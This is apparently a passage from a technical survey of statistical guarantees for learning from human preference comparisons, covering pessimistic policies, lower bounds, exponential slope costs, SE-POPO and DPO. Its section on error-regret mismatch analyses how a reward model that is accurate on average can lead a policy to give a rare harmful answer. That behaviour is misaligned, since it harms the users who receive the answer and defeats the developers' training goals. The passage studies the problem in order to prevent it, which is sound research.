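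The responses A, B and C from the first section have features (1, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, 99% of them between A and B and 1% between C and B. With δ = 0.05, s = 0.105 and a leading constant of 1, f is 0.067. Suppose also that B's features are the reference vector, and that the fitted reward is 0.2 higher for A than for B and 0.3 higher for C than for B. A greedy policy would pick C. The pessimistic policy subtracts a penalty of 0.068 for A and 0.67 for C, which gives scores of about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.37 for C, so it picks A.

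Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy satisfies

gap ≤ constant × √((d + ln(1/δ))/(s²n) + λB²) × Λ.

The proof splits the gap into three differences, as in the first section for a learned reward, but uses the pessimistic scores. The first is the best policy's true value minus its score, the second is the best policy's score minus the chosen policy's score, and the third is the chosen policy's score minus its true value. The second is at most zero because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest score. The third is at most zero whenever the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, because a policy's score is its lowest plausible value and so cannot exceed its true value. Any two points of the ellipsoid are at most 2f apart, so the first difference, and therefore the gap, is at most 2fΛ.

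For a greedy policy, the last bracket is the amount by which the fit overestimates the response with the highest estimated reward, and the coverage of the best policy does not limit it. Pessimism removes this bracket, so the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. The same proof works for any comparison policy, not just the best one. In the example with A, B and C, the chosen policy earns at most 0.14 less than A, but the guarantee against C allows a loss of up to 1.35.

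In the four-response problem, response 4 has a coverage factor of √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1. (The paper prints it without the square root.) Responses 1 and 2 depend on the first weight, so their coverage factors are about √n. Their penalties therefore do not shrink as n grows, and are large enough to rule both out. The policy first picks response 3, which has no penalty but a reward 0.1 below that of response 4. It switches to response 4 once that response's penalty falls below 0.1, which takes roughly 30,000 comparisons with a leading constant of 1 and δ = 0.05.

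Zhu and colleagues also simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, running 100 trials at each size. The greedy policy did not improve with more comparisons, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. A decline with so few comparisons suggests that they used a much smaller penalty than a leading constant of 1 would give.

Pessimism takes a lot of computation, because scoring each policy requires solving a minimization problem. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a greedy policy is enough when the objective also penalizes departures from a reference policy. The four-response problem has no such penalty, so the two results are compatible.

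### How many comparisons the bound requires

If λ is zero and the leading constant is 1, solving the theorem for n gives

n = Λ²(d + ln(1/δ))/(s²ε²).

With d = 100 features, δ = 0.05, Λ = 2, s = 0.105 and ε = 0.1, the term d + ln(1/δ) is about 103, and n is 4 × 103/(0.105² × 0.01), or about 3.7 million. The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | Comparisons required |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 million |
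| ε from 0.1 to 0.05 | 14.9 million |
| δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 | 3.9 million |
| d from 100 to 4,096 | 149 million |
| Λ from 2 to 10 | 93 million |

Halving the gap quadruples n, as in the two-response case of the first section. Cutting the failure probability by a factor of 100 increases n by only 4.5%, because ln(1/δ) is added to d and rises only from 3.0 to 7.6. Because n is proportional to the square of the unspecified leading constant, a constant of 3 instead of 1 would raise n from 3.7 million to 34 million.

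Coverage can easily matter more than the number of features. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is usually the binding constraint in offline learning, and gives the example of a model with only five features whose data barely overlap with the best policy. The coverage factor Λ can also grow with the number of features d. If the compared pairs spread evenly over all d directions, and the policy's average difference from v has the same length as a typical compared difference, then Λ = √d. With 100 features Λ is 10, and n grows as d² instead of d. A coverage factor of 2 at d = 100 therefore assumes either that the comparisons concentrate on the directions that matter or that the policy's average features lie close to v.

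Labellers often rank K responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. To train the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model, OpenAI split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this method satisfies the same bound, with n now counting rankings. Their bound for fitting the probability of the whole ranking requires K⁴ times as many rankings to guarantee the same error, or 6,561 times as many for K = 9. However, the whole-ranking fit had the smaller error in their simulations with K = 4 and K = 9, and it is provably more efficient for very large n. They attribute the K⁴ factor to a loose proof.

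### A matching lower bound

Zhu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the factor Λ√(d/n) by more than a constant. For any Λ of at least 2, any d above 6 and any large enough n, every algorithm has a gap of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage factor at most Λ.

The construction uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. People compare response 1 with response 3 in only a fraction 2/Λ² of cases, and response 2 with response 3 in the rest. At each prompt, response 1 is either better or worse than response 2 by the same small amount m. An algorithm has about 6n/(dΛ²) comparisons involving response 1 at each prompt to find out which, and detecting a difference of m takes on the order of 1/m² comparisons. If m is of order Λ√(d/n), the algorithm can do little better than guess at a constant fraction of the prompts, and it loses m at each prompt where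 it guesses wrong.

With a constant of 1, the lower bound for the numerical example is Λ²d/ε² = 40,000 comparisons, compared with the 3.7 million that suffice. Nearly all of this 93-fold difference comes from the factor 1/s², which is 91. The lower bound contains no s because all rewards in the construction are close to zero, where the logistic function is steep. The two bounds therefore depend on coverage, d and n in the same way, but they leave open how many extra comparisons a small slope requires.

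*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that relies on comparisons of responses sampled from a fixed policy. The bound applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It again depends on coverage and dimension, so skipping the reward model does not remove that dependence.

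### The choice of reference vector

The theorem holds for every reference vector v, but Zhou and colleagues object that it gives no clear guidance on choosing v, and that with v = 0 the bound may not approach zero as n grows. The first factor of the bound is of order 1/√n only if λ is of order 1/n. If the comparisons leave some direction uncovered and φ − v has a component in it, the second factor, Λ, is then of order 1/√λ, or √n, so the bound does not shrink as n grows.

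Zhu and colleagues had noticed this difficulty and illustrated it with two responses, A and B, whose comparisons leave the first weight undetermined. With v = 0 and their recommended λ, the bound stays near 1.4B times the constant, whether n is a thousand or a billion. If v is instead set to the features of response B, the coverage factor of A is at most 1 and the bound goes to zero as n grows.

A bad choice of v can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose there is also a response D with features (0, 0) that has never been compared with anything. With v = 0, D has no penalty and scores 0. The penalties on A and B do not shrink, and when the constant B and the leading constant are both 1, the scores of A and B stay below 0 for every n. The algorithm therefore always picks D. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.2, D's reward is 0.7 lower than A's, even though the data clearly show that A beats B.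 With B's features as v, D gets the large penalty, and the algorithm picks A once there are enough comparisons.

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Zhou and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of a reference policy, and measure coverage by the relative condition number, written R here. R is the largest value of a ratio computed for each direction in feature space. The numerator is the mean squared difference, along that direction, between the comparison policy's responses and the reference policy's responses. The denominator is the mean squared difference, along the same direction, between two responses from the policy that generated the data.

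Suppose the policy that generated the data answers A or B with equal probability. If it is also the reference policy, R is 1 for a comparison policy that always answers A. If the reference policy always answers D, R is infinite, which is a reason for the developer not to choose that reference policy. Whenever R is finite, the gap is at most 2√3 × √(dR) times the error of the fit, so for fixed d and R the bound approaches zero as that error does.

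The result is an extra factor of √d. With R = 4 and d = 100, the product dR = 400 replaces Λ² = 4 in the earlier formula, so the number of comparisons needed rises from 3.7 million to 374 million. This is a worst case over all policies with the same R. For a particular comparison policy, one can compute Λ directly from the features and the data, and it may be far smaller than √(dR).

### Reward classes beyond linear functions

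Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that depends on the reward function's curvature and does not shrink as n grows. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) avoids this term by not measuring the error in the weights.

Their algorithm, FREEHAND, fits a reward function from any chosen class by maximum likelihood. It then keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best. For each policy, it finds the kept function under which the policy does worst relative to a reference distribution of episodes, and it returns the policy with the highest worst case. If the class contains r*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most ε once n is of order

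Q² ln(N/δ)/(s²ε²),

where Q is a coverage coefficient and N is the bracketing number of the class.

A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, whose choice probabilities differ by at most 1/n. N is the smallest number of brackets needed so that every function in the class lies between the two members of at least one. An infinite class can thus be treated like a finite list, and ln N replaces d. For linear rewards, ln N is of order d ln(n) when the features and weights have length at most 1. The result differs from the linear theorem by what Zhan and colleagues describe as additional logarithmic factors. With the numbers used above and all constants set to 1, these factors raise n from 3.7 million to about 65 million.

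The coverage coefficient Q is the largest ratio of two errors across the candidate reward functions in the class, or zero if no ratio is positive. The numerator is the error in the comparison policy's average advantage over the reference distribution. The denominator, which the data control, is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences over the compared pairs. If Q = 2 and a function is off by 0.05 on the compared pairs, it underestimates the comparison policy's advantage by at most 0.1. For linear rewards, Q is no larger than Λ when both are measured on the same dataset.

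Q is zero when the comparison policy produces exactly the reference distribution. Using the responses in the dataset as the reference therefore guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the trained policy is at least as good as the average of those responses, even if the dataset is small.

Coverage is much harder to obtain when people compare whole episodes. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses actions independently at each of ten steps and picks the best policy's action half the time. At each step, the ratio between that action's frequency under the best policy and its frequency in the data is 2. For whole episodes the ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because only one episode in 1,024 follows the best policy throughout. With twenty steps it is about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that in the worst case the required n grows in proportion to the whole-episode ratio, and that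 good coverage of single steps does not guarantee a vanishing gap, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps. Numerical rewards at every step would not have this problem. A restricted reward class helps, because Q can then be much smaller than its worst-case value, the square root of the whole-episode ratio.

If the environment is also unknown, FREEHAND also keeps a set of plausible environments and takes the worst case over both sets. This adds a term to the bound, but single-step coverage is enough to control it. Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues propose a practical version that replaces the limit on the likelihood with a penalty.

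Pessimism is harder to apply when people compare single actions within a longer task by the total reward that would follow under the best policy. Zhu and colleagues explain that these comparisons give a confidence set only for the value of actions under the best policy, while a pessimistic score needs one for their value under every policy. For this case, Zhan and colleagues return to a greedy policy and assume that the best action rarely beats another by only a tiny margin.

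### Faster rates when the best response leads by a fixed margin

Such margins can make learning much faster. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose true rewards differ by 1, so that 73% of people prefer the better one. A policy that follows the majority of n comparisons loses reward only if that majority favors the worse response, which has probability at most e^(−0.12n). This bound falls from 0.25% at 50 comparisons to 0.0006% at 100, while a bound of order 1/√n would fall by only 29%.

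Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar result for linear rewards with finitely many prompts and responses. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, limits the share of wins in each compared pair to the range that bounded rewards allow, then converts it into an estimated reward difference. For a pair that nobody compared, it writes the feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs, and adds up their estimated reward differences with the same weights. It uses the valid weights that give the smallest variance. It then picks the response that beats all others by these estimates.

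With three responses A, B and C, the difference between C and A is the difference between C and B minus the difference between A and B. If the comparisons are again split 1% and 99%, the variance of the estimated difference between C and A is proportional to 1/0.01 + 1/0.99 ≈ 101. Chen and Tan divide this number by the square of the best response's lead over the inferior one, and define the hardness h of a problem as the largest such ratio over all inferior responses at all prompts. If C is the best response, h is 404 when C leads both others by 0.5 and about 40,400 when it leads them by 0.05.

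For large enough n, the expected loss of RL-LOW is at most e^(−n/(ch)), where c is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. No algorithm can improve the dependence on h in general. Chen and Tan show this by pairing a problem with another whose hardness is at most eight times as large. No algorithm's expected loss can shrink faster than this bound on both problems, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

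The exponential rate is compatible with the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues because RL-LOW's guarantee concerns a single problem whose margins stay fixed as n grows, while in the lower bound the difference m between the two best responses shrinks. RL-LOW also needs good coverage of every inferior response, since it uses no pessimism. In the four-response problem, only a 1/n share of comparisons involves the first weight, so the hardness h is at least n and the exponent n/h never exceeds 1.

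Chen and Tan argue that the pessimistic theorem cannot give an exponential rate, because that would require setting δ to about e^(−n/h), and h is not known in advance. This is a limit of the theorem and does not show that pessimistic policies learn more slowly in practice. Because h is unknown, a developer also cannot use RL-LOW's bound to calculate how many comparisons to collect.

Language models receive so many different prompts that some will have two responses that are almost equally good. A single near-tie makes h enormous, although choosing the worse response there adds almost nothing to the expected loss. Chen and Tan also prove a bound that is more informative for such problems. It limits the expected loss of RL-LOW to order 1/√n for every n and does not depend on the margins. Converting the theorem of Zhu and colleagues into a bound on expected loss gives order √(ln(n)/n), which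 is slightly worse.

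## The exponential cost of near-certain comparisons

The bounds for fixed datasets contain the factor 1/s², where s is the slope constant. This factor grows exponentially as the range of rewards widens. It stayed below 100 in most of the numerical examples so far because their rewards had a narrow range.

When one option almost always wins, we learn which option is better but very little about how much better it is. Suppose A beats B in 1,000 comparisons out of 1,000. This happens 72% of the time if the true difference in reward is 8, 96% of the time if it is 10, and almost always if it is 20. The size of the difference shows only in upsets, the rare comparisons that the worse option wins, and estimating a large difference to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 of them.

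| Reward difference | Chance of an upset | Slope s | 1/s | 1/s² | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 | 510 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0066 | 150 | 23,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million | 2.2 million |

The last column grows with 1/s, much more slowly than 1/s². The observed share of wins has a standard error of √(s/n), and dividing by the slope gives an error of 1/√(sn) in the reward difference. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much noise as a 50–50 comparison would have, which adds another factor of 1/s to the number of comparisons required. Part of the 1/s² in the theorems therefore comes from the method of proof.

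### Where the factor enters a proof

A likelihood-based proof first bounds the error in the predicted choice probabilities. With |R| candidate reward functions, the average squared error is at most of order ln(|R|/δ)/n, regardless of the slope s. The proof then divides the probability error by s to bound the error in rewards. For a reward error of 0.1, the probabilities must be accurate to within about 0.02 if rewards differ by at most 1, and to within 0.0000045 if they can differ by 10. The required n grows with the inverse square of the permitted probability error, so dividing by s multiplies n by 1/s².

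Any worst-case bound that uses this conversion includes the factor in some form, as do the pessimistic bounds for fixed datasets, the preference-to-reward interface, and most bounds for online learning. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list several earlier algorithms for linear rewards whose total loss during learning grows with 1/s, and one for a more flexible class whose loss grows with 1/s².

A bound on win rates can avoid the conversion only if the algorithm does too. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures loss by win rates, but its bound is still exponential in the size of the reward weights. Its algorithm favors responses with uncertain rewards, and the formula for that uncertainty contains 1/s.

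### The conjecture, and why weak opponents waste comparisons

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) called exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and noted that all earlier guarantees had it. Their algorithm, XPO, adds a term to DPO that encourages the policy to try new responses. The bound on its gap contains e^(2R_max), where R_max is the range of the rewards, so the number of comparisons needed grows with e^(4R_max). At R_max = 5, this factor alone is about 485 million.

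Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, read this as a conjecture that the exponential dependence might be unavoidable, and refuted it for online learning. They attribute the dependence to the choice of which responses to compare. XPO and several other methods compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, the model before preference training. As the current policy improves, its responses win almost every comparison, even when they are far from the best.

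Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two candidates have rewards of 5 and 6. The candidates beat the reference 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Identifying the better candidate from these win rates with 95% confidence takes about 2,800 comparisons. If people compare the two candidates directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 11 comparisons are enough.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that better analysis cannot remove the weak-opponent rule's exponential dependence on R_max. In its example, three responses have rewards of 0, R_max and R_max − 2, and the reference policy nearly always gives the first. With probability at least 1/64, the learner's policy stays at least 0.01 below the best for up to e^(R_max)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds at R_max = 10.

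Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, which is partly why Xie and colleagues chose the reference policy as the opponent. Li and Yan give an example in which an existing algorithm keeps comparing two equally bad responses and never tries the good one. With probability at least 16%, it stays at least 0.5 below the best for e^(R_max/β)/2 rounds, where β is the penalty weight for departing from the reference policy. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is again about 11,000 rounds. The exponential number of rounds here comes from poor exploration, since the slope causes little difficulty when the reward range is this small.

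### SE-POPO, step by step

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues, SE-POPO, keeps the opponent fixed for a while and then replaces it with a better one:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. For T rounds, draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask a person to choose. After each round, select the reward function that maximizes the log-likelihood of the labels plus a bonus, and switch to the policy that is best under that function, including the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy.
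3. Make the new opponent a random mixture of the T policies from these rounds.
4. Run steps 2 and 3 R_max times in total, rounding up, and return the last mixture.

The bonus in step 2 is a constant times the predicted rate at which the new policy would beat the opponent, whereas earlier algorithms used the predicted reward. Because the labels directly measure win rates, Chen and colleagues can bound the loss in win rate without dividing by s. In each interval, the average win rate against the opponent falls short of the best policy's by at most order √(d ln(|R|/δ)/T), plus a term proportional to β. As in DPO, one can rewrite the objective to fit the policy directly.

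A policy with a high win rate against a poor opponent may still be far from optimal, but it is guaranteed to be a better opponent for the next interval. Suppose the best response's reward is 10 higher than the opponent's, so it wins 99.995% of the time. A response that wins 99% of the time must have a reward about 4.6 higher than the opponent's. The proof relies on a gain of only 1 per interval, so it needs about R_max intervals.

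When the opponent's reward is within 1 of the best, a small shortfall in win rate means a small loss in reward. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is at most 20 × R_max times the shortfall. With R_max = 10, a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points means a loss of at most 0.2. If the opponent's reward were 10 below the best, the same shortfall could mean a loss of 3.1.

### The theorem and its assumptions

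With probability at least 1 − δ, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best using, up to logarithms, on the order of

d R_max⁷ ln(|R|/δ)/ε² comparisons,

provided β shrinks faster than 1/√T. The seventh power comes from adding up errors. The chance that the final opponent is still more than 1 below the best is of order R_max² √(d ln(|R|/δ)/T), and each such failure can cost up to R_max. Setting the product to ε makes T proportional to R_max⁶, and there are R_max intervals.

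For d = 100, a million candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05, R_max = 10 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the range), the formula without constants gives 100 × 10⁷ × 16.8, or about 17 billion comparisons. Replacing R_max⁷ with 1/s² would raise this to about 800 billion.

The polynomial R_max⁷ is smaller than XPO's e^(4R_max) at every range, but it is smaller than 1/s² only when R_max is below about 1.8 or above about 6.6. If people pick the wrong option by accident 1% of the time, no pair can have an observed Bradley-Terry difference above ln 99 ≈ 4.6. At that range, 1/s² is about 10,000 and R_max⁷ is about 44,000. The theorem helps most when labels are extremely consistent, as they might be when a program checks answers to questions with one correct solution.

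The assumption about d is more worrying, because the theorem requires the win probability itself to be a linear function of d features, which is generally false when the reward is linear. For other function classes, Chen and colleagues replace d with a coefficient related to the eluder dimension and defined for win probabilities. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues that the ordinary eluder dimension must grow with 1/s when a logistic function is applied to a linear reward. If Chen and colleagues' coefficient also grows this way, the exponential factor could return in the term that replaces d.

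Li and Yan avoid this problem by treating the responses as a list of A options with no features. Their algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the opponent changes every round. Without a penalty for departing from the reference policy, its total loss over T rounds is of order (A^1.5 R_max^1.5 + A² R_max)√T, up to logarithmic factors. For A = 10 and R_max = 10, reaching an average loss of 1 would take about 4 million comparisons. The conjecture is therefore false at least for short lists of responses, regardless of whether the linear assumption holds.

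### Experiments with language models

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, with labels from a reward model instead of people. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with DPO repeated on fresh responses. The first two columns below give win rates over the starting model, judged by the reward model used in training.

| Method | Prompts like those in training | AlpacaEval prompts | AlpacaEval 2 score | MT-Bench score |
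|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO scores best in every column, but mostly by small margins. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, and Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed in such training can shift win rates by 3 to 4 percentage points. The largest gain is on AlpacaEval 2, which Chen and colleagues also used to choose the size of the bonus. Zhang and colleagues later published the same comparison with error bars of about 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Their averages for the first iteration match the earlier ones to the last printed digit, so this is probably not an independent replication.

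These results also provide little evidence about the choice of opponent. The three methods differ only in their bonus. The code draws both responses from the current policy in every case, and it leaves out the schedule of intervals that the theorem requires.

A separate experiment with repeated DPO does vary the opponent. After three iterations, the model trained on pairs from its own current policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, and the model trained against the starting model's responses beat it 89.4% of the time. Their average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, as its text and main results show.) The diagnosis predicts this pattern, since a win rate near 90% over a weak opponent hides large differences in reward.

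### What remains for fixed datasets

SE-POPO depends on replacing weak opponents, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. Some exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed is then unavoidable. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 10 and 11, and the dataset compares each of them 1,000 times with a response worth 0, but never with each other. There is a 94% chance that both win every comparison, in which case no algorithm can tell from these labels which is better. Choosing correctly with 95% confidence would take about 400,000 comparisons.

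That is about 150 times the 2,800 needed when the rewards were 5 and 6. The increase matches the growth of 1/s, whereas 1/s² grows about 21,000-fold. The bounds for fixed datasets may therefore considerably overstate how many comparisons are needed. They also use the smallest slope the reward class allows, even if the dataset contains only close pairs. In a large dataset, the precision of a maximum-likelihood fit depends on the slopes at the pairs people actually compared.

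Work from 2026 has not removed the factor. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026), which fits two reward functions to two sets of labels on the same pairs, still assumes a lower limit on the slope over all allowed weights. Some developers generate eight responses to each prompt and keep only the best and the worst, which tends to produce lopsided pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies how this selection changes the margins between responses and the connectivity of the compared pairs. Large margins are an advantage, however, if one needs only the order of the responses.

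Even well-matched pairs can require exponentially many comparisons if they rarely include the responses that the best policy would give. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a lower bound for pairs from a fixed starting policy, in which the coverage factor can reach about e^W, where W is the size of the reward weights divided by the penalty weight. At W = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and reducing the error in the policy to 0.01 takes on the order of 220 million comparisons from the starting policy. Repeated DPO with fresh responses needs about 100,000, because each batch covers the best policy's responses better than the last. The paper also gives a method that calculates before training which extra pairs to compare. This method removes the dependence on coverage and needs only two rounds of data collection.

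## Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

A learned reward can have a low expected error on the data distribution even though the policy that maximizes it has a large gap. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. (Regret is another word for the gap.)

Their analysis leaves out sampling noise, so it contains neither n nor δ. The error is what a developer would measure on a huge test set from the same source as the training data.

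### A rare response with a wrong score

Suppose a chatbot receives a dangerous request and has three possible responses.

| Response | True reward | Share of the data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| Vague answer | 0.6 | 29.9% | 0.6 |
| Harmful answer in an unusual style | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1 |

The learned reward is exact on 99.9% of the data. Its average error is 0.001 × 1.1 = 0.0011, about 0.1% of the range of true rewards. But the policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives the harmful answer and loses 1, the largest possible loss.

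The linear bounds for fixed datasets use the root-mean-square error, which is 1.1 × √0.001 ≈ 0.035. That is 32 times the average error, so a developer who reports only the average makes the same mistake look smaller.

The paper's first author, who posts as Lukas (2025), gives a similar example in which a cat emoji replaces every space in the harmful answer. People can phrase a harmful answer in so many styles and languages that some versions are bound to be rare in the data. In the table above, 1,000 pairs of independently drawn responses have a 13.5% chance of not containing the harmful answer.

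### The order of the quantifiers

Let e be the permitted average error, as a fraction of the range of true rewards. Let L be the gap to avoid, as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution safe if every reward function with an average error of at most e leads only to policies with a gap below L. A single exception makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to find it.

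They prove two results that seem to conflict:

- For every data distribution that gives each state and action some probability, and every L above 0, there is an e small enough to make the distribution safe.
- For every e, however small, there are realistic data distributions that are unsafe.

The first result allows the error level e to depend on the distribution, while the second fixes e before choosing the distribution. Every distribution with full support therefore has its own safe error level, but no single level is safe for all of them, so a test error of 1% does not by itself guarantee a good policy.

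For a single prompt, the first result holds whenever e is below mL/√2, where m is the probability of the rarest response. With m = 0.001 and L = 0.5, that is 0.00035. The exact limit in the example is 0.001, because raising the harmful answer's learned reward from 0 to 1 adds 0.001 to the average error and makes that reward equal to the refusal's. Fluri and colleagues show that their general formula is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. A language model has so many possible responses that m, and therefore the permitted error, is practically zero.

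The second result is that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a gap of at least L and the states and actions it visits have a total probability below e. A learned reward can be very high on those states and actions and correct everywhere else, so it can favor the bad policy.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose at least 1/e bad policies visit entirely separate states and actions. Their shares of the data distribution add up to at most 1, so at least one policy has a share of e or less. With e = 0.01, a hundred harmful answer styles are enough to make every distribution unsafe. Collecting more data on one style doesn't help, because it lowers the share of the others.

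Fluri and colleagues also give an exact test for training without a penalty. It is a list of linear inequalities in the data shares. In the example, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of the refusal, the vague answer and the harmful answer. One of three changes ties the harmful answer for the highest reward with the least error: raising its reward to 1, moving its reward and the refusal's to 0.6, or lowering the other two rewards to 0. The distribution is safe for L = 0.5 if p₃, 0.4p₁ + 0.6p₃ and p₁ + 0.6p₂ are all greater than e. Equal shares would be safe for any e below one third, about 333 times the limit with the original shares. But a developer can't run this test in practice because the coefficients depend on the true rewards.

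These results all describe the worst case. Lukas notes that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The proofs allow the learned reward to take any value on any response, whereas a real network tends to give similar responses similar rewards. But restricting the reward functions that can be learned does not fully solve the problem, because Zhu and colleagues' greedy policy failed with a linear reward. The results do not cover pessimistic policies, because those policies do not maximize the learned reward.

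### Training with a penalty

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for training with the usual penalty for departing from a reference policy. If the reference policy is not optimal under the penalized true reward, training is guaranteed to improve on it when the learned reward's error is small enough. But a data distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to what some worst possible policy does. The threshold depends on the penalty weight β and the environment.

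A separate theorem covers RLHF with a KL penalty and comparisons of responses from the reference policy. Whatever the mix of prompts, the data are unsafe if every prompt has some low-reward response that is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy.

Suppose the shares in the table are the reference policy's probabilities, and β = 0.1. The best penalized policy multiplies each probability by e^(learned reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The harmful answer reaches a probability of 99% when its learned reward is about 2.1. The average error is then 0.0021, only twice what is needed without the penalty. Over pairs of different responses from the reference policy, the predicted choice probabilities are off by 0.2 percentage points on average.

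The penalty works much better if the fit keeps learned rewards between 0 and 1. The harmful answer's learned reward is then at most 1, and the answer's probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.14%.

### Ranking accuracy

The same learned reward, with 2.1 for the harmful answer, orders 99.5% of those pairs correctly. This share, called ranking accuracy, is a common test for reward models, but it is an even weaker guide to the policy than average error. It ignores the size of each mistake and counts all pairs equally, while a policy that maximizes the learned reward depends only on which response scores highest.

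Suppose 100 responses have true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the policy picks whichever response the reward model ranks highest. A model that moves the worst response to the top and keeps the others in order gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so it is 98% accurate, but its policy's true reward is 0.99 below the best possible. A model that reverses the order of the bottom 50 responses is only 75% accurate, but its policy is optimal because the best response is still ranked first.

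Accuracy also depends on how hard the test pairs are. Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on it from a simple observation: a pair stays in the right order if the error in its reward difference is smaller than the true difference, or margin. For any k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (mean squared error)/k².

Suppose 90% of the test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, and the mean squared error of the learned differences is 0.01. Then the accuracy is at least 90% − 4% = 86%.

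The mean squared error is in turn at most a complexity term, which depends on the reward class and n, divided by the connectivity of the data. For any two functions in the class, we can divide how much they disagree on the compared pairs by the variance of their disagreement over the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If it is low, two functions can agree on nearly everything people compared and still rank the test responses differently. In the example, cutting the connectivity to a quarter of its value could raise the squared error to 0.04 and lower the guaranteed accuracy to 74%.

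In a synthetic test with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. Models trained on the new scores ranked the items more accurately, especially when there were few comparisons. The best item was the same in both cases, so the higher accuracy came from an easier problem. In another test, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high. Choosing data to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

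The tests on public datasets described in the first section also show that connectivity is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, had about a quarter of the connectivity of those from HH-RLHF but gave slightly higher accuracy, at 74.8%.

These results apply to pairs from a chosen test distribution. A developer could use the results to predict how well a policy will perform only if the test pairs included the responses the policy gives after training, but those responses do not exist when the developer tests the reward model.

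### A true reward outside the class

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares reward learning with DPO when r* lies outside the reward class. Its analysis assumes a single step, linear rewards and log-linear policies, for which a response's log-probability is linear in its features, up to a constant for each prompt.

DPO treats β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward of a response, where π and π_ref are its probabilities under the trained and reference policies. DPO therefore uses a policy class but no separate reward class.

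Let a be the approximation error, the largest difference between r* and its closest function in the reward class. Let K be the KL divergence between the best policy in the policy class and the best penalized policy overall. Without constants and the slope factor, the bounds on the gap are

- reward learning: Λ√(d/n) + 2a, and
- DPO: Λd/(βn) + the smaller of 2a and βK,

plus, in both cases, a cost of the penalty that is at most β times the KL divergence between the truly best policy and the reference policy. Here d and Λ refer to reward features in the first bound and to policy features in the second.

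The term 2a comes from the argument in the first section, with H = 1 and a reward error of a, and it does not shrink as n grows. Reward learning can at least avoid the loss from the penalty by setting β to zero. DPO needs a positive β, because β is in the denominator of the first term of its bound. But if β shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) and K stays bounded, DPO's whole bound goes to zero.

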